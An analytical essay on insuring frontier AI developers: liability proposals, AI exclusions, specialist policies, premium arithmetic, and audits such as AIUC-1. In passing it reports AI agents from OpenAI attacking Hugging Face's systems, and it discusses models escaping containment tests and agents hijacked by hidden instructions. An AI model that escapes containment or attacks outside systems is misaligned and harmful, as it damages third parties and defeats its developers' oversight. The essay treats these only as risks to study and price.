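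Trout finds plenty of room for improvement in frontier AI, but not mainly for the reason Weil gives. He estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could pay that themselves, so insuring them for it would not give victims much more to claim. He also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. If he is right, having more money at stake would change developers' behaviour less than Shavell's formulas predict.

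Trout is more worried about other pressures:

- Developers are racing for a market that their leaders think could decide humanity's future, and precautions against rare disasters do little to help them win.
- Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy much of it.
- One developer's accident could damage the reputation of the whole industry.
- Founders of technology companies tend to be optimistic, and the one who moves fastest may be the one who most underestimates the danger.

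A correct premium would not remove the pressure on developers to release first. Suppose two developers each expect to gain $500 million by releasing a model first, and a two-week containment test would cut each one's expected damages by $50 million. A $50 million discount on the premium would persuade neither to wait. But if the same insurer covered both, it would have no reason to favor either, and it could make the test a condition of cover. Both would then have to wait two weeks, and neither would lose its place.

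That argument works best with a single insurer, or with several that insist on the same conditions, so Trout wants one specialised insurer to dominate the market. Weil instead relies on competition between insurers to keep premiums accurate. Competition lets developers shop for a lenient insurer, but a monopoly insurer's mistakes are harder to notice.

Concern for a shared reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's builder, and embarrassing details about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other nuclear companies pressed them to settle. He uses the story to show how closely the companies depended on one another, but it also shows them suppressing information that might have helped the public judge the risk.

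### Applying the test to a frontier developer

In his second step, Trout considers the customer, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. The table shows how his main factors apply to a frontier developer today.

| Factor | A frontier developer's situation | Does it favour insurance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and size of customers | About five large companies, so an insurer could study each one closely | Yes |
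| Who gets hurt | Often strangers, who cannot protect themselves by buying from someone else | Yes |
| Size of the policy | Large policies get the most attention from insurers, but nobody has to buy one | Only if the law requires it |
| Visibility of precautions | An insurer would need inside access and scarce expertise | Not yet |
| Record of past losses | Some smaller accidents and no catastrophe | No |
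| Pace of change | New models within months, while a policy usually lasts a year | No |
| Deliberate misuse | Criminals adapt to safeguards, and insurers have struggled with this in cyber insurance | No |
| Delay before a claim | Short for a break-in, perhaps years if someone steals a model and uses it later | Depends on the harm |
| Liability rules | Almost no court decisions about catastrophic harm from AI | No |
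| Type of insurer | No mutual or specialist insurer for AI catastrophes | Not yet |

Some factors matter much more than others, so counting the rows would be misleading. If an insurer can't see a developer's precautions, it can't reward them with a discount, enforce them as a condition of coverage or inspect them, and having only five customers would be of little use.

The long delay before some claims is also a serious problem. Asbestos insurers faced huge claims decades after workers had breathed in the dust, when some of the companies responsible had closed and higher premiums could no longer change their behavior. If someone stole a model this year and used it in an attack in 2031, the insurer covering the developer now might have dropped it years before the attack and might owe nothing.

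Insurers' record with new dangers is uneven too. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses' lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns. This fits Trout's finding that insurers do worst with dangers they have overlooked. Frontier developers have named many of the dangers they worry about, but there may be others nobody has thought of.

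### What would have to change

Trout doesn't expect insurers to make frontier AI much safer under current policy, and he thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. His example is a rule that applies to many developers and their business customers, requires about $100 million of cover, and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Under that rule, insurers would sell many small policies, wait to see what claims came in, and spend little on any one customer. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

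Trout's own plan is the $2 billion requirement for the few leading developers, which they would meet through a mutual or a joint pool. With that much to lose on each policy, the insurer would have to study the risk before any claims came in. Trout also wants liability to be clear and preferably strict, so that the insurer would save more by preventing harm than by clever legal work.

These changes would make several of the table's unfavourable answers favourable, but they would not make precautions easier to see. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could price the risk of individual AI companies, given how poorly they have priced cyber risk. Trout accepts that this would be hard, but replies that insurers could still require particular safeguards, such as protection against hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, and base premiums on rough measures such as the size of a company's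 operations.

Roughly estimated premiums would discourage developers from expanding too quickly, which Trout considers useful in itself, but they would not reward better containment or monitoring. To reward those safeguards, an insurer would have to test them, and it would be competing with auditors and governments for the few people who can.

Trout also worries that successful private regulation could discourage the government from building its own expertise. He thinks self-regulation in nuclear power has worked partly because the government can revoke a plant's licence. Michigan's insurers also worked alongside state inspectors, who were backed by heavy federal penalties for hiding a leak. If Congress replaced public oversight of frontier developers with insurance, it would go well beyond what either industry has tried.

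## Can frontier AI be insured now?

A business that uses AI can buy insurance against the AI's mistakes, usually with cover of no more than $25–50 million. A frontier developer can apparently buy a few hundred million dollars of cover, well short of the $2 billion that Trout would require. Weil's and Trout's proposals depend on cover for developers, but nearly all the new insurance products are for businesses that use the developers' models.

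### Insurers are taking AI out of ordinary policies

Insurers wrote most of today's business policies before generative AI became common, so the policies don't mention it. If a clinic's AI agent gives a patient harmful advice, the clinic's insurer may have to pay, although it never considered that risk when it set the premium. Insurers call this *silent cover*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Its 37 co-authors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its lead author, Trout, works for AIUC, which sells the explicit cover that the report recommends instead.

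Many insurers are now getting permission to exclude AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, made its first generative AI exclusions available in January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI this year, and by April state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests.

Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a customer slips on a wet floor and sues the shop, alleging that an AI system had scheduled the cleaning badly. Under that wording, the insurer could refuse to defend the shop even if the shop had no such system.

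An insurer with permission to exclude AI may still cover it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. But insurers may reduce coverage further, because the Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy in October 2025. Of the 112 combinations, insurers covered 13, partly covered 9 and excluded 90. This count overstates the gap, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. Product liability insurance generally pays when a faulty AI product injures someone, and cyber insurance pays for privacy breaches. But some risks had no cover under any policy.

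A business relying on silent cover might also find out only after an accident that it isn't covered. For example, a cyber policy may cover the actions of a "user", and if it defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not pay for damage by an AI agent acting on its own.

### Policies for businesses that use AI

Some specialist insurers now sell explicit AI cover. CSIS describes these products, among others:

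| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit or main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than agreed | The insurer and customer agree on a measure of accuracy or errors beforehand |
| Armilla AI | False or inaccurate output, poor performance, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Harm from AI agents | Up to $50 million, and the agent needs a certificate under AIUC's standard |
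| AXA XL | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large businesses |

Businesses need this cover partly because developers accept little liability to them. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a clinic paid $60,000 in that period and lost $5 million because of a fault in the model, it could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. The main exception is copyright and similar claims, which the large developers promise to cover for their customers. The limit doesn't bind third parties such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models attacked it.

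These policies are weak evidence that anyone would insure a developer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model, because one failure could affect thousands of customers at once. A developer's own policy would have to cover that kind of failure.

### What frontier developers carry

The best-known figure dates from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Semafor noted that accounts of the amount differed. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity (capital they are willing to commit) for developers of frontier models.

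Claims against AI developers already exceed $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, at least partly from its own funds. A $300 million policy would have paid at most a fifth of the settlement. OpenAI faces copyright claims from the New York Times and a group of authors, as well as a lawsuit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The copyright cases show that a developer can owe more than its insurance would pay, although they have little to do with the accidents that Weil wants insurers to prevent.

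The available cover might be enough for an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power to improve the defences of the wider AI community. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its analysis. This was a request for help rather than a court's estimate of the damage, but an insurer could afford a claim of that size.

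Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October in preparation for selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warned in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise.

Companies use such filings to list almost anything that could go wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list also includes Dario Amodei's reputation. The warning therefore doesn't show how likely such a loss is, but it is consistent with what Kalinich says from the insurers' side.

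Anthropic has much more money than any insurer would offer it in cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times the amount of OpenAI's reported policy. It could pay any claim that private insurers would currently cover, so it has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. For now it could even pay for a $100 billion disaster, which weakens the argument that leading developers are judgment-proof. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and much of the cash could be gone before a court awarded any damages.

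OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, insurers they would own themselves, but these would only set aside the companies' own money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts a larger role for the wider market, in which large businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate. It also predicts that private insurers will offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones.

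### Setting a price without past losses

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there are few claims for AI, and their sizes vary enormously. A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Old claims also go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims involve much less capable agents than today's.

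The report proposes that insurers develop incident data, catastrophe models, standards, clear contracts, better assessment of customers, new pricing methods, monitoring during the policy, and careful investigation of claims. Underwriters would use these together.

**Incident data** would give a starting estimate of how often things go wrong. AIUC analyzed public data and found that from 2023 to 2025, AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the two years. The data are noisy and mix very different kinds of incident. The worst incidents also seem to be getting more expensive, so an insurer could have fewer claims per customer and still lose more money.

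Sharing data can also prevent accidents. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists have pooled information about claims since the 1980s and used it to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and drugs probably contributed too.

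CSIS wants a similar shared database for AI. Companies would report minor incidents anonymously in return for some legal protection, and the law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

Evaluations can partly replace a claims record. Suppose testers run 10,000 practice conversations with a customer service agent, and it wrongly promises a refund in five of them, at an average cost of $200. A business that has a million conversations a year should expect 500 mistakes costing $100,000 in total, or thereabouts. The insurer would need to know how much the business uses the agent, so the report suggests getting usage records from the company that supplies the model.

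This method works much less well for rare accidents. If a model had a one in a million chance of escaping each time someone tested it, 10,000 tests would probably show no escapes. Testers could still attack the containment system to find weaknesses, but the underwriter would have to guess how often a weakness would lead to an accident.

Safeguards and the customer's industry would then raise or lower the price. In one experiment, researchers tried to make several companies' models reproduce copyrighted books. The results differed greatly, although the models were about equally capable. The companies' safeguards seem to explain the difference, so an insurer that charged them all the same price would overcharge the careful ones.

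**Scenario models** estimate how many customers a single failure could affect. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a claim for the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about 10 a year and rarely more than 20. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same model, one fault could produce 1,000 claims and cost the insurer $1 billion. This is a realistic worry because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

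The remaining parts of the plan support these estimates. Clear contracts define which losses the insurer covers. The insurer can test a customer's system against standards, use monitoring to check whether the customer has changed it since the test, and use investigations to improve its next estimate. To enforce an exclusion for faults in the underlying model, for example, the insurer needs records that show where a fault began.

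Most of this insurance is designed for the many businesses that use AI. There are only about five frontier developers, so an insurer cannot spread its risk in the same way and has to charge more for uncertainty.

### How a tenfold disagreement changes the price

Suppose a developer wants $200 million of cover in case its models break into other companies' computers, and any claim would use up the full amount. The figures here are invented. Incident data suggest that the average developer has a 2% chance of such a claim each year. Tests show that this developer contains its models unusually well, so the underwriter halves the estimate to 1%. Expected claims are therefore $2 million a year.

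A scenario model suggests that the same accident would often lead to claims on other policies, so the underwriter adds another 50% of the expected claims. The insurer also sets aside the full $200 million and wants a 5% return on that money for taking a risk it does not understand well. Its running costs are $1 million.

Two other underwriters accept everything except the 1% estimate:

| Part of the premium | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 10% |
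| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected claims | $0.2 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| Claims on other policies | $0.1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Return on capital | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Running costs | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Premium** | **$11.3 million** | **$14 million** | **$41 million** |

Raising the estimated probability from 0.1% to 1% adds less than a quarter to the premium, because most of the premium pays for capital, but raising it from 1% to 10% almost triples the premium. This gives some support to Weil's argument that an insurer doesn't need an exact probability, as long as everyone agrees that it is low.

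If the insurer charged $14 million and the true chance was 10%, it would lose an average of $7 million a year on this policy. A developer that knew its risk was 10% would be keen to buy at that price. One that knew its risk was 0.1% would probably decline if it had billions in the bank, because it would be paying $14 million to cover expected claims of $200,000. The insurer would then attract mostly dangerous customers, a problem called *adverse selection*.

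Making insurance compulsory would stop the safer developer from declining, but the insurer would still need an auditor's help to tell the two apart.

### An insurer's own safety standard

AIUC already uses audits this way for businesses' AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers data protection, limits on what an agent can do, resistance to attack, and prevention of errors. A business must be certified before AIUC will insure it, and outside testers repeat the tests every quarter. AIUC also updates the standard quarterly, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit against it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became one of the first named customers in February 2026.

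On 19 October, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint service that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

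Desai considers the service promising, but warns that better testing methods cannot guarantee credible results if assessors lack independence. Her firm, Schellman, has an interest in the service's success. It was the first firm AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, according to Fieldguide (2026), a company whose AI agents Schellman certified.

The business that wants the certificate seems to pay the tester. CSIS says businesses buy certification voluntarily because it gets them insurance, and companies normally choose and pay their own SOC 2 auditors, so the auditor has the usual reason to please its client. Unlike in an ordinary audit, however, AIUC accredits the auditors and uses their results to decide whom to insure. If certified agents kept causing claims, AIUC would have reason to tighten the standard or drop a careless auditor. Ronen's plan for company accounts would have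 gone further by having the insurer pay the auditor too.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest, since an easy standard could attract more customers. The threat of claims should discourage this, but how much depends on who pays them. Armilla, for instance, is a managing general agent, a firm that assesses customers and sells policies on behalf of other insurers. Those insurers provide the capital, so Armilla may have much less to lose from misjudging a customer's safety than Weil's argument assumes. A law based on his plan would need to make the assessor share the losses, or ensure that the insurers monitor its assessments closely.

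AIUC-1 was also built for agents that businesses sell or use, not for a frontier developer's training runs and unreleased models. A developer could have a certificate for its customer service agent while another of its models escaped from a test.

### Would better information bring insurers back?

Insurers may be retreating because nobody can price the risk, or because nobody has given them enough information to price it.

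The Geneva Association's assessment contains evidence for both explanations. It applied nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable, and generative AI failed three. CSIS consistently names two of them as the largest possible loss and insurers' lack of information about their customers. In one place it gives the third as the average size of a loss, and in another as the frequency of losses. Better information would help with an unknown average or frequency, but it would not reduce the largest possible loss.

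CSIS thinks the lack of information is the most basic problem, and that the others would be easier to fix once insurers could see what their customers were doing. It cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which complained in June that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restricted access to their strongest models. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs and speed up work on standards, so that insurers have reliable audits to use. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, paid for the analysis.

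CSIS also answers Weil's objection that developers would choose lenient IVOs. An insurer that relied on an IVO's report would still have money at risk, so it would have reason to distrust a lenient IVO. This is a sensible way to combine the two proposals if insurers can reject a report or order their own tests. If the law made them accept every licensed IVO's verdict, they would have to rely on mistaken verdicts too.

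The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think both explanations exaggerate the problem. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and that a separate AI insurance market will develop as the cyber market did. The new products partly support their view, though the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If the main problem is information, insurers should offer higher limits or lower prices to customers with good audits, and narrow their exclusions as incident data accumulate. If nobody can price the risk, audits should make little difference, and insurers would keep limits low and wait for the government to cover the largest losses.

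The evidence from businesses so far favours the information explanation. AIUC sells cover only to certified customers, and Beazley, another insurer, requires customers to answer questions about how they govern AI. For developers, better information probably solves less of the problem. In the worked example, even an insurer that knew the chance was only 0.1% would need $200 million of capital, although it would probably accept a lower return on a risk it understood. CSIS itself recommends preparing a government backstop for the largest losses, which audits alone wouldn't make insurable.

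If an insurer raised one developer's coverage limit after an auditor with inside access found its containment sound, and cut another's after a bad report, that would help show which explanation was right. Growth in the AI insurance market would not, because cyber insurers built a profitable business without learning to assess their customers' systems from the inside.
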